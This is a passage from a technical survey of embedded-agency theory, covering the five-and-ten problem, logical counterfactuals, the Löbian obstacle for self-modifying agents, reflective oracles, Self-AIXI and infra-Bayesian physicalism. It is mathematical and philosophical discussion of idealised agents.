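*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* uses a similar idea without an oracle. The agent looks for proofs that an action yields at least a certain utility and takes the action with the highest proven minimum. If it has enough time to prove that taking the ten yields at least 10, the action it takes must have a proven minimum of at least 10. Since the proof system is sound, the proven minimum for the action it actually takes is correct, so the agent receives at least 10. A spurious proof that the five yields more cannot lead the agent to take the five, because the system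 would then have proved something false about the action taken.

### Acting against proofs about oneself

Vladimir Nesov suggested a more direct rule. If the agent can prove that it won't take some action, it takes that action immediately. The rule is known as "playing chicken with the universe". It ensures that no sound system can prove in advance that the agent will avoid an action, so the agent cannot derive spurious conclusions from such a proof.

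In 2011, Vladimir Slepnev combined this rule with an oracle in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent works in three steps:

1. If the formal system proves *A*() ≠ *a* for some action *a*, take *a*.
2. For every action *a*, find a utility *u* for which the system proves "if *A*() = *a*, then *W*() = *u*". If some action has no such proof, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest utility.

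The oracle lets the agent consider proofs of every length. An earlier version limited proof length, which Slepnev disliked because the world program gives no reason to choose one limit over another.

He tests the agent on Newcomb's problem. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. A second box always contains $1,000. The agent can take either the opaque box or both. The world program calls *A* twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to pay out. The system can prove from this code that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000.

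The argument must also rule out proofs of other utilities. Suppose the system proved that taking one box yields $42. Together with the honest proof, this would imply that the agent doesn't take one box. The first rule would then make the agent take one box, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore proves only the honest utilities, and the agent takes one box. The system can't rule out the other proofs itself, because the argument relies on the system's soundness.

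Slepnev's agent is guaranteed to take whichever action the system proves to be best, if there is one. But the provably best action need not be the best. Suppose the five always pays 5, while the ten pays 10 unless the system can prove that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays 0. If the system is sound, no such proof exists for an agent that follows Slepnev's rules, so the agent would receive 10 if it took the ten.

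However, the system can prove that the ten pays 0. There are only two ways the agent could take the ten:

- It could take the ten because of the first rule. The system would then have proved that the agent won't take the ten, so the ten would pay 0.
- It could take the ten after comparing utilities. It would then need a proof that the ten pays more than 0, which amounts to a proof that "*A*() ≠ 10" is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, the system would then prove "*A*() ≠ 10", and the first rule would already have applied.

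In both cases the ten pays 0, so the agent prefers the five. It chooses wrongly here by following the same rule that protects it in Newcomb's problem. This world violates Benson-Tilsen's assumption because the payment depends on what is provable about the agent as well as on what it does.

Benson-Tilsen also finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge. It is unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities. Taking any action it considers impossible may only force such an agent to give that action an infinitesimal probability, one that is positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

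### Uncertainty about one's own code

A common objection is that no real agent can be certain of its own code, let alone of the hardware that runs it. The objection is strong against the literal proof, which needs an exact description of the agent. It also avoids a related problem for agents that use conditional probabilities. Evidential decision theory rates an action by the utility the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, the probability of any result *B* given that action is

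$$P(B\mid A=10)=\frac{P(B,\,A=10)}{P(A=10)}=\frac{0}{0}$$

If the robot is slightly unsure what it will choose, this number is well defined but may still be unreasonable. Suppose the robot expects to take the five unless a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, which has a one-in-a-million chance. A damaged robot would take the ten but usually drop it, ending up with $2 on average. The robot then expects $2 if it takes the ten and $5 if it takes the five, so it takes the five. It was right about what it would choose, and it never gathers evidence that an undamaged robot would keep the ten.

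*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes the same error in an agent that takes its own choice of the best action as a sign of damage. Given that choice, it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. The conditional probability describes what could have caused the action, but the agent needs to know what the action would achieve. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still follow the original argument on the assumption that it does.

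They also consider making the agent sometimes take an unexpected action, which is known as epsilon-exploration. In one version, a probabilistic variant of Nesov's rule, an agent that is too sure which action it will take does a different one. If the robot faces the choice often enough, it will sometimes take the ten while undamaged and learn that it keeps the money.

This works when an action has the same results whether or not it is predictable. In Demski and Garrabrant's counterexample, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may overlook a rare, random theft but would never hire an agent with a policy of stealing. An agent that learned about theft only from its random explorations would conclude that stealing is profitable.

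People have no trouble taking the ten. Someone who knows she will take it may think she would take the five only if she were blind. That prediction is odd, but it still makes the five look worse. Demski and Garrabrant use the example because even this simple choice between two banknotes lacks a satisfactory definition of what would happen if the agent chose differently. They don't expect future machines to get stuck on it.

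### Recent work on logical counterfactuals

A logical counterfactual states what would follow if a logically false statement were true, such as "*A*() = 10" for a program that returns 5. In ordinary logic, anything follows from such a statement, so one response is to change the logic. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) studies conditionals with impossible assumptions. Its example is the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle, which is impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true, but "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false.

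In this logic, a model can contain impossible worlds as well as possible ones. A selection function *f*(*w*, φ) picks the worlds that matter when someone in world *w* assumes φ. The conditional "if φ, then ψ" is true in *w* if ψ holds in all of these worlds. "If the robot took the ten, it would get nothing" does not follow merely from the fact that the robot takes the five.

However, the logic doesn't determine what the robot would get instead. Huang and Wen distinguish worlds that obey classical logic but break other necessary truths, such as one where gold has atomic number 50, from worlds that break classical logic itself. If a world where *A* returns 10 belongs to the first group, some fact about computation must be different there, and the selection function has to specify which one. If it belongs to the second group, the model can assign truth values to statements there arbitrarily.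 Huang and Wen prove general results about selection functions that meet certain conditions, but an agent would need one particular function.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the rules for knowledge and belief instead. It shows that several standard logics become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referential statements, and presents two logics that avoid this. Such a logic might block the step from "a proof would make this true" to "this is provable". The agent would still need a way to evaluate actions it does not take.

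*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) moves the choice outside the agent. It defines functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, as a search through all possible policy programs for the one that achieves the highest utility in a computable model of the environment. For the two notes, this means running the model once with a program that takes the five and once with a program that takes the ten. The second run yields more, and no spurious proof can affect the comparison.

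Benson-Tilsen had already noted that this substitution evaluates actions correctly if the world responds only to what the agent does. He studied proofs instead to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a rewritten version of *A*. A search that replaces *A* only in the robot leaves the prediction unchanged and selects taking both boxes. It will select taking one box only if someone marks the predictor's program as a second place to substitute the policy. Program search therefore works well once all such places are marked in the model, but finding them is a large part of the original problem.

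### The same problem for a percept maximiser

The five-and-ten problem does not depend on the agent having goals about the world. Suppose the robot cares only about a reward signal equal to the value of the note, so that *W*() returns the reward instead of the money. The argument still holds, because it uses only the fact that *W* returns a number that depends on *A*(). A percept maximiser inside its own world program would take the five for the same reason.

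| | The action is a free input | The model computes the action |
|---|---|---|
| Utility depends on percepts | AIXI compares actions directly | Joint AIXI needs a rule for actions it may not take |
| Utility depends on the world | Mennen's agent compares actions directly | Dai's agent needs such a rule too |

Joint AIXI, the percept maximiser that Wyeth and Hutter built to predict its own actions, never divides by zero, because Solomonoff's distribution gives every finite history a positive probability. But it treats its own actions as evidence, which Wyeth and Hutter describe as a kind of evidential decision theory. If it is damaged in the simplest hypotheses where it takes the ten, it can make the same mistake as the robot with the cosmic ray. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) found two natural ways to extend evidential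 decision theory to an agent that acts many times, so choosing that theory does not settle which rule the agent should use.

Treating one's own action as evidence can also help a percept maximiser. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, reward-seeking agents have hypotheses about entire universes that include the agents themselves. If two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma, each can infer that the other will make the same choice, so both cooperate.

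The problem arises only if the action is a fact in the model and the agent can draw conclusions about that fact before choosing. Nesov's rule limits those conclusions but leaves the action inside the world program. Newcomb's problem, by contrast, needs only a predictor in the environment. A Cartesian AIXI that plays it repeatedly can learn to take one box, because a world program that pays $1,000,000 for that action gives the same percepts as one with a predictor.

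A percept maximiser that chose its whole policy before the coin toss would decide to pay in counterfactual mugging, because paying gives it the higher expected reward. So even willingness to pay in this case doesn't require goals about unseen facts.

Goals about the world change which logical consequences of a decision matter. Suppose the same program runs in two robots in different cities, and each robot can light a lamp. A percept maximiser can ignore the other robot if it will never receive a signal from that city. A fact maximiser whose goal is to have lamps lit must count both lamps, so it has to work out that its decision also determines whether the other robot lights its lamp.

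## Agents that predict themselves and build successors

Suppose a robot that tends a set of lamps can replace its own software. To decide whether to install a new program, it has to predict what that program will do. AIXI's formula does not include this step, because it assumes that the same formula will choose the best action in every later cycle. An embedded agent's later self is part of the world, and the agent may damage, copy or improve it.

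Two bodies of theory deal with agents that predict themselves and build successors. In proof-based work, the agent reasons in formal logic about its successor's code. In predictive work, the agent learns from its history how it tends to act, much as it learns about its environment.

### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that build successors of the same general design, which can build further successors. Such an agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action serves its goal.

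Let *T* be the formal system in which the robot looks for proofs, and let *S*(*a*) be the statement that action *a* is safe, meaning that it leaves the lamps lit. The robot considers a successor that follows the same rule but searches for proofs more cleverly. It could argue as follows:

1. The successor takes an action *a* only if it has found a proof of *S*(*a*) in *T*. The robot can verify this from the successor's code.
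2. If *T* proves *S*(*a*), then *S*(*a*) is true.
3. Every action the successor takes is therefore safe.

For the second step, *T* would have to prove □*S*(*a*) → *S*(*a*) for every action, including smashing the lamps. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove that every action is safe. If *T* can also prove that smashing the lamps is unsafe, it is inconsistent. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot complete the second step, so the robot cannot approve the successor, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

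The robot's designers can use the same argument because they believe that the theorems of *T* are true, a belief that is not itself a theorem of *T*. The robot could also approve a successor if it could foresee every action and prove each one safe, but then it would have little to gain from a successor that finds better plans. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* considers an agent that can't foresee every action but must still reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself.

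### A successor that only has to match its fallback

The obstacle also blocks much more modest changes. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, adapt Orseau and Ring's setting, in which the world runs the agent's code and may alter it. Each action includes an external move, such as moving an arm, and the program that will run next, so keeping the old program is also a choice of successor.

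Their agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever component, the suggester, that its designers do not fully trust. The suggester may propose another action together with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it uses the fallback.

Suppose the proposed action *a* installs a successor with the same architecture. After the agent has made observation *o*, the expected utility of *a* is

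$$EU(o,a)=P'(*)\,EU'_*+\sum_{o'}P'(o')\,EU'(o',\pi'(o'))$$

Here *o′* is the successor's next observation and π′ is its policy. The asterisk marks the case where the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so the machine no longer turns observations into actions as expected. If this breakdown has probability 0.1 and utility 0.2, and the successor's own fallback is worth 0.7 after any observation, the successor is worth 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.65 even if it never improves on that fallback. If the old fallback is worth 0.6, installing the successor looks clearly better.

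The agent only has to prove that the successor will do at least as well as its own fallback. The successor departs from the fallback only after proving that the alternative is at least as good, but the agent must again assume that what the successor proves is true. If both use the same system, that assumption lets the agent prove, by Löb's theorem, that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback.

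Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same difficulty, and Fallenstein and Soares point out a second one. The machine must prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on without it, but it cannot prove that its own proof system is consistent. If the system were inconsistent, it could prove anything, so a machine that carried on might accept a proof recommending the best possible policy. The machine therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

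### The procrastination paradox

Adding the missing trust as an axiom leads to bad decisions. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants someone to press a button eventually and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will still get pressed later, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

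An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, avoids this because it cannot prove that its next version's proofs are reliable. It finds no justification for waiting, so it falls back on pressing the button. The Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox are thus parts of the same problem, and a repair for the obstacle must not bring back the paradox. Replacing proofs with probabilities does not automatically help. A system by Paul Christiano and others did this to avoid the obstacle, but it had the paradox in almost the same form.

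One could also require only that the successor follow the same rules as its creator, without requiring that its actions be safe. The robot can check this from the code. But if the rule permits either pressing the button or creating a successor that follows the same rule, it again permits waiting forever.

### Weaker and weaker systems

The simplest repair lets each successor use a weaker system than its creator. The first system, *T*<sub>0</sub>, is ZFC, and each *T*<sub>*n*+1</sub> is *T*<sub>*n*</sub> plus the axiom that whatever *T*<sub>*n*</sub> proves is true. An agent that uses *T*<sub>7</sub> can approve a successor that uses *T*<sub>6</sub>, and so on down to *T*<sub>0</sub>. These systems are consistent if certain very large infinite sets exist, an assumption mathematicians also use to show that ZFC is consistent. However, this argument allows the agent only seven rewrites, and each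 successor can prove less than its creator. Starting from *T*<sub>1000</sub> would only raise the limit to 1,000 rewrites.

Fallenstein found a better sequence, in which each *T*<sub>*n*</sub> trusts *T*<sub>*n*+1</sub>, so the index rises with each rewrite and the rewriting can continue forever. The trust covers only statements of the form "for every time ℓ, ψ holds", where a computer can check ψ for any particular ℓ. "Up to time ℓ, the lamps have stayed lit" can serve as ψ if the environment is computable. "Someone will press the button at some time" does not have the required form, because no finite amount of waiting could refute it.

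Comparisons of total utility fit the form if the agent discounts the future. Let γ<sub>*t*</sub> be the weight of step *t*, where the weights have a finite sum, and let *u*<sub>*t*</sub> and *v*<sub>*t*</sub> be the utilities, between 0 and 1, that the new plan and the fallback yield in that step. The new plan is at least as good if, for all *M* and *N*,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{M}\gamma_t u_t+\sum_{t=M+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\;\ge\;\sum_{t=0}^{N}\gamma_t v_t$$

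The left side adds the most that the new plan could still earn after step *M*. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the agent earns 1 in every step from the moment it presses the button. For the plan of never pressing, the left side at *M* = 0 is 0 + 1/2. Pressing at once has already earned 3/4 by *N* = 1. A finite calculation can therefore refute the claim that never pressing is just as good.

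The drawback affects goals without a preference for earlier results. A fact maximiser that wants a certain diamond to exist eventually, and doesn't care when, is in the same position as the agent with the button. The designer must also define the expected utility of every action in the language of set theory, and Fallenstein and Soares note that this definition contains essentially the agent's whole model of its environment. They concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they use it because it suits reasoning about the source code of future versions, which an agent may want to be very sure about.

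### Trusting one's later beliefs

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, shows how an agent can trust its later beliefs without proving that they are correct. A logical inductor is a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as a theorem prover lists more proofs. Each probability acts as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices must prevent any trader with an efficient strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

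This condition implies a kind of self-trust. Conditional on the inductor assigning a statement a probability above 0.9 on some later day, its current probability for the statement is, in the limit, at least about 0.9. The law of total expectation gives an ordinary Bayesian agent similar trust in its later beliefs, but that agent already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. A logical inductor works out these consequences over time, so it can defer to its later beliefs about mathematics as more accurate than its current ones.

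The inductor avoids Löb's theorem because its trust is approximate and not a proof. On day *n*, it can assign a probability close to 1 to the claim that its proof system has no proof of a contradiction up to, say, 2^*n* symbols long. Its probability that there is no such proof of any length stays strictly between 0 and 1, even in the limit. The inductor can also handle a sentence that is true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below 0.5 that day. If the probability were clearly below 0.5, the sentence would be true and the probability too low, and if it were clearly above, the sentence would be false and the probability too high. Over time, the inductor's probabilities for such sentences approach 0.5.

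The theorem is of limited help to a robot that wants to build a successor. It holds in the limit, so it gives no guarantee for any particular day. It also concerns later beliefs of the same procedure, while a successor may be a different program that makes choices. The robot could use an inductor to estimate whether the new program will keep the lamps lit, but someone would still have to express "the lamps are lit" as a statement about a program. If the robot's actions depended on the inductor's probabilities, it would also face again the problem of working out what would follow from an action it doesn't take.

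### Reflective oracles

The predictive work begins with a problem in AIXI. No program can compute AIXI's choices, so none of its hypotheses exactly describes a second AIXI. Having the agents simulate each other does not help, because the first would simulate the second simulating the first, and so on forever.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles to deal with this. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can flip coins and consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program prints 1 with a probability above a given number *p*. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher than *p* and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

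This freedom prevents contradictions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself prints 1 with probability above 1/2. It prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle says yes with probability *r*, the program prints 1 with probability 1 − *r*.

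- If 1 − *r* is above 1/2, the oracle must always say yes. Then *r* is 1 and the program never prints 1, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − *r* is below 1/2, the oracle must always say no. Then *r* is 0 and the program always prints 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − *r* is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, and saying yes half the time is consistent.

An oracle that could only give fixed answers would fail on this program. If oracles can randomise, a fixed-point theorem shows that some oracle answers all such questions about all programs consistently. No computer can replace it exactly, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses for each answer that converge to the right one, although the program cannot determine when they have reached it.

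Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.6, prints 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever without printing anything. The oracle may divide the missing 0.2 between 1 and 0 in any way that keeps its answers consistent, so it behaves as if the probability of a 1 were some number from 0.6 to 0.8. Rescaling, which repaired joint AIXI's predictions, would give exactly 0.75.

An AIXI-like agent can use the oracle to plan. Suppose it expects a total reward of 0.8 from one action and 0.5 from another, on a scale from 0 to 1. It constructs a program that prints 1 with probability 1/2 + (0.8 − 0.5)/2 = 0.65 and asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2. If the oracle answers yes, the agent takes the first action. If the two actions have the same value, the probability is exactly 1/2, and the oracle may answer at random, so the agent may take either action. The agent is therefore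 a program with access to the oracle, and if its hypotheses are all the environments that such programs can compute, they include environments with other agents like it.

### Learning to predict an equal

AIXI lacked what is called a grain of truth here. An agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the actual world, including the other agents' strategies. The agent's forecasts then converge to the true probabilities, as Solomonoff's do in a computable world. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used this condition in 1993 to show that players in a repeated game learn to play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

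Such beliefs are hard to construct. If the first player adds the second player's strategy to its hypotheses, its own best strategy may change. The second player must then add this new strategy to its hypotheses, which may change its best strategy too. Wyeth and colleagues cite one small set of strategies that avoids this problem, but it is suited to a single known game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each strategy, the player cooperates until a certain round or until anyone defects, then defects in every later round. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent uses, the best reply is in the same set.

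Reflective oracles allow a much larger set of strategies. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the strategies computable with a given oracle include all computable strategies and best replies to beliefs that cover the whole set. For example, in matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match and the other if they differ. Two Bayesian players who know the rules, and who care almost only about the current round, come close to choosing each side half the time. A Bayesian player never has to randomise, but here each player's two options become equally good, and the oracle breaks the tie.

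Another result covers players who know neither the game nor that other players exist. Each player uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Over time, the probability that each player's policy is within any chosen margin of the best reply tends to 1.

All players must use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for real agents. They suggest this assumption may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The objection matters less for an agent that uses the oracle only to predict itself.

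### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt et al., 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own behaviour instead of planning it. The agent has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. For each action, it estimates the reward it would collect if it took that action now and then behaved as it predicts it would. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

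At first, this amounts to planning one step ahead. But the self-model learns that the agent takes the better option at each step, so its forecasts come to include a step of planning. Planning one more step on top of such a forecast gives two steps of planning, then three, and so on. Catt and colleagues showed that under certain assumptions Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, which plans as far ahead as it can.

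The example of a robot with a locked cupboard shows why assumptions are needed. Each morning, the robot can wait for a reward of 0.6 or fetch a key for no reward. If it has the key, it can open the cupboard in the afternoon for a reward of 1 or leave it shut for no reward. If its self-model gives the two afternoon choices equal probability, fetching the key has an expected reward of 0.5, so the robot waits and never gets the key. Unless its self-model can generalise from its other choices, the robot never learns that it would open the cupboard. AIXI would plan both steps and fetch the key.

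The convergence proof excludes such cases by requiring what *Self-Predictive Universal AI* calls reasonable behaviour "off-policy", meaning after actions the agent would not normally take. The loss from following the self-model after such an action must not be much larger than the loss after a normal one. In the example, the robot loses 0.5 on average by following it once it holds the key. Wyeth and colleagues report that nobody has shown that any pair of hypothesis sets meets this condition. The proof also assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among its hypotheses about itself, and they show that this holds with a reflective oracle.

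*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) suggests a way around the condition. The agent picks an action at random with a small probability τ, and otherwise follows Self-AIXI's rule. If τ is 0.05, the robot sometimes fetches the key by chance, and when it does, it then opens the cupboard 97.5% of the time. Its self-model learns this, the value of fetching the key approaches 0.975, and the robot starts fetching it on purpose. The paper proves that the agent's performance eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible. However, the agent never stops taking occasional random actions. That is acceptable for an agent outside its environment, but a robot whose arm can reach its own circuit boards may destroy itself by chance.

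Agents could also use self-prediction instead of proofs about their successors. If a robot has installed 20 updates and kept the lamps lit after each one, its self-model could predict that it will do the same after the next update. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this prediction, but the prediction isn't guaranteed to hold for an update unlike the earlier ones. The convergence results don't cover it either, because they assume that the same rule chooses every action.

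### One model for the agent and its world

Self-AIXI keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the environment, so it learns nothing about other agents from its own choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, combines the two models in hypotheses about whole universes, so the agent can learn about a similar agent by observing itself, and about itself by observing that agent.

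Solomonoff's prior gives shorter programs more weight, which makes universes with such similarities more probable. Suppose the shortest description of a policy needs 30 bits and that of an environment containing another agent needs 40. If the two agents share most of their code, a program for the whole universe might need only 50 bits. Apart from a constant factor, this combination is 2^(30 + 40 − 50) = 2^20, or about a million, times as probable as it would be if the policy and the environment were independent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that some pairs have arbitrarily large similarity, regardless of which universal machine is used to define the lengths.

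To give these agents a grain of truth, the paper extends the earlier results with reflective oracles and also proposes an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. This oracle answers questions about a single predictor, whose hypotheses may consult that same predictor. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not reassign the probability of programs that never finish, but it requires all agents to share one prior and limits how many steps ahead they can plan.

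Agents that plan only a few steps ahead rely on the same off-policy condition as Self-AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues show that Solomonoff-style predictors violate this condition. They avoid this problem by letting the agents plan further ahead as time passes. In the cupboard example, planning two steps ahead would be enough.

The agents then converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts optimally under its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. This guarantee is weak in environments where the rewards are also uncertain. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, however bad, forms such an equilibrium for some beliefs, similar to those of an agent with a dogmatic prior.

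### Goals about the world in a learned model

In each of these predictive theories, the agent maximises rewards it receives as percepts. The proof-based agents can have goals about lamps or diamonds, but a designer has to write the world model that defines them.

| Agent | Source of its world model | What it values | How it treats later selves and equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Soares's proof-based agent | The designer | Anything the formal language can define | Approves successors whose proof systems it can trust |
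| AIXI with a reflective oracle | Learning from percepts | Rewards | Learns to predict equals |
| Self-AIXI | Learning from percepts | Rewards | Learns to predict its own actions |
| Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agents | Learning from percepts and its own actions | Rewards | Learns to predict itself and its equals together |

An AIXI agent with a reflective oracle could use Mennen's utility function over world programs in place of rewards. The agent would then have goals about the world, learn its model and recognise agents as powerful as itself. But the utility function would still have to identify lamps in any program, and the oracle can assign a percept to a program that never finishes computing one. The agent may therefore predict a bright reading from a run in which no completed calculation settles whether the lamp is on. The agent can also learn the oracle's probabilities by querying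 it repeatedly, without running the program. This is convenient for a percept maximiser, but a fact maximiser needs the contents of the program's memory.

Dai's updateless agent could likewise consider every world program instead of a list from its designer. It would then have goals about the world and treat its own choice as a fact in it. However, this version needs preferences over the runs of all programs, as well as the "mathematical intuition" that Dai left undefined. A logical inductor is a natural candidate for the mathematical intuition, but its probabilities do not by themselves determine what would follow from actions the agent never takes.

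Everitt and colleagues prove that "realistic" agents keep serving their original utility function. This is a partial counterexample to the claim that no work combines self-modification with goals about the world. The theorem allows utility functions over whole histories, so it also covers a self-modifying fact maximiser if the agent has a finite life and a designer has converted its goal into such a function. The counterexample is only partial because the agent is outside its environment, knows exactly how each modification will change its choices, and has a utility function that already includes a solution to ontology identification.

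Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism is the most direct attempt to combine goals about the world with a learned model in one theory. Its agents' goals depend on which computations run. No such theory has become standard in the way AIXI has for percept maximisers. *Embedded World-Models* still lists the grain of truth, logical uncertainty and ontological crises as separate problems.

Ideally, we could prove that a fact maximiser that learns its model and rewrites itself never approves a rewrite that lowers the expected amount of diamond, as its original goal defined it. Fallenstein's rising sequence of proof systems would support part of a proof, provided that the goal discounts the future and each step's utility is computable. The grain-of-truth results would show that the agent's forecasts of its percepts converge. Neither result shows that its beliefs about unseen diamonds converge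 to the truth, or that "diamond" still refers to the same thing after a successor adopts a new ontology.

In the example of the balance with two pans, suppose the robot uses program A, which tracks both pans, and considers a successor that uses program C, which tracks only the tilt. C is shorter and predicts every reading equally well, so comparing their predictions gives no reason to reject C. If the robot can calculate the successor's choices, it can simulate them in A, see that the successor would not fill both pans, and refuse to install it. If the successor is too complex to simulate, the robot needs a general proof that the new model preserves its goal, and nobody has yet stated what such a proof would have to establish.

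## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: values over which computations run

A goal written in terms of one model of physics can stop making sense when the agent adopts another. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is meant to prevent this by stating goals in terms of computations, which a universe can run whatever it is made of. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) presents the theory as a solution to naturalized induction, so it should also work for agents that are part of the world they model. Kosoy has since renamed the theory formal computational realism.

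AIXI's hypotheses map actions to percepts. A physicalist hypothesis instead consists of a set Φ of possible physical universes, each with its complete history, and a joint belief about which of them is real and what programs output. The set Γ contains every way of assigning outputs to the programs under consideration. If the only program tests whether a certain large number is prime, Γ has two members, "yes" and "no". Only one is correct, but an agent that hasn't done the calculation doesn't know which. If a calculator in the agent's world runs the test, the joint belief links the calculator's display to the program's output. Γ also assigns outputs to programs that never halt, which is harmless because no observation could contradict them.

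Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, made of particles, fields or cells, but all hypotheses share Γ. Percepts are no longer part of the hypothesis. In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy illustrates why this matters with the example of a towel landing on an agent's camera. AIXI may give significant weight to a hypothesis in which a constant of nature changes whenever every pixel is black, because its hypotheses are about pixels and this exception adds only a few bits. A hypothesis about physics would have to pick out this one camera from everything else in the universe, so the same exception would take far more bits to describe.

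### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

An agent smaller than its world can't have an exact hypothesis about all of it. An ordinary Bayesian agent can then be wrong even about the parts it could have learned. Suppose it observes a series of bits in which the true chance of a 1 is 0.6 at even positions and 1/3 at odd positions. It has two hypotheses, one giving chances of 0.6 and 0.5, and the other 0.5 and 0.4. The first is right about the even bits, but the second fits the whole series better. As data accumulates, the agent becomes certain of the second hypothesis and stays wrong about the even bits.

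An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can make a claim about the even bits and leave the odd ones open. The set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The agent rates each option by its worst expected result across the set and chooses the option with the best rating.

For example, a robot can press one of two switches to light a lamp. The left switch works with an unknown probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and the right switch works with probability 0.7. Under the worst-case rule, the robot presses the right switch, because the left switch's probability could be as low as 0.6. Averaging the range evenly would give the left switch 0.75 and reverse the choice. The worst-case rule guarantees at least a 0.7 chance of lighting the lamp, as long as the true probabilities are in the set the robot considers.

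Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty without a definite probability. A physicalist agent has it within each hypothesis but can still give ordinary probabilities to whole hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel use losses instead of utilities, so their agent minimises its largest expected loss.

### When a universe runs a program

Kosoy counts a universe as running a program if the universe would look different had the program returned something else. The bridge transform formalizes this criterion for any physicalist hypothesis. It adds a set α to each pair of program outputs *y* and physical universe *x*, where α contains the members of Γ that *x* does not rule out. The universe runs the prime test if α contains only "yes", but if α contains both "yes" and "no", nothing in the universe depends on the answer.

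Suppose the calculator has a faulty display that shows the right answer with probability 0.9. This is the same as a display that shows the program's output with probability 0.8 and otherwise picks an answer at random, since 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Only the first case requires the program. For an agent with no information about the output, Kosoy and Appel prove that

$$\text{greatest probability that the program is not running}=1-d(\varphi_{\text{yes}},\varphi_{\text{no}})$$

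Here φ<sub>yes</sub> and φ<sub>no</sub> are the distributions over physical universes for the two outputs, and *d* is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any single event. In the example, *d* is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the result is 0.2. It would be 0 for a perfect display and 1 for one with no connection to the program.

The general definition works by substitution. Take a candidate belief θ about the triples (*y*, α, *x*), where *y* always belongs to α. Then apply the following test:

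1. Choose a rule that replaces each *y* with some member of Γ.
2. Apply the rule to θ and delete every triple whose new *y* lies outside its α.
3. Ignore α, and check whether the original hypothesis allows the resulting belief about *y* and *x*.

The bridge transform is the set of all θ that pass this test for every rule. The test ensures that if α leaves two outputs open, the hypothesis allows either of them with the same physical universe. Because the deletions can leave a total probability below 1, the theory uses weights that sum to at most 1.

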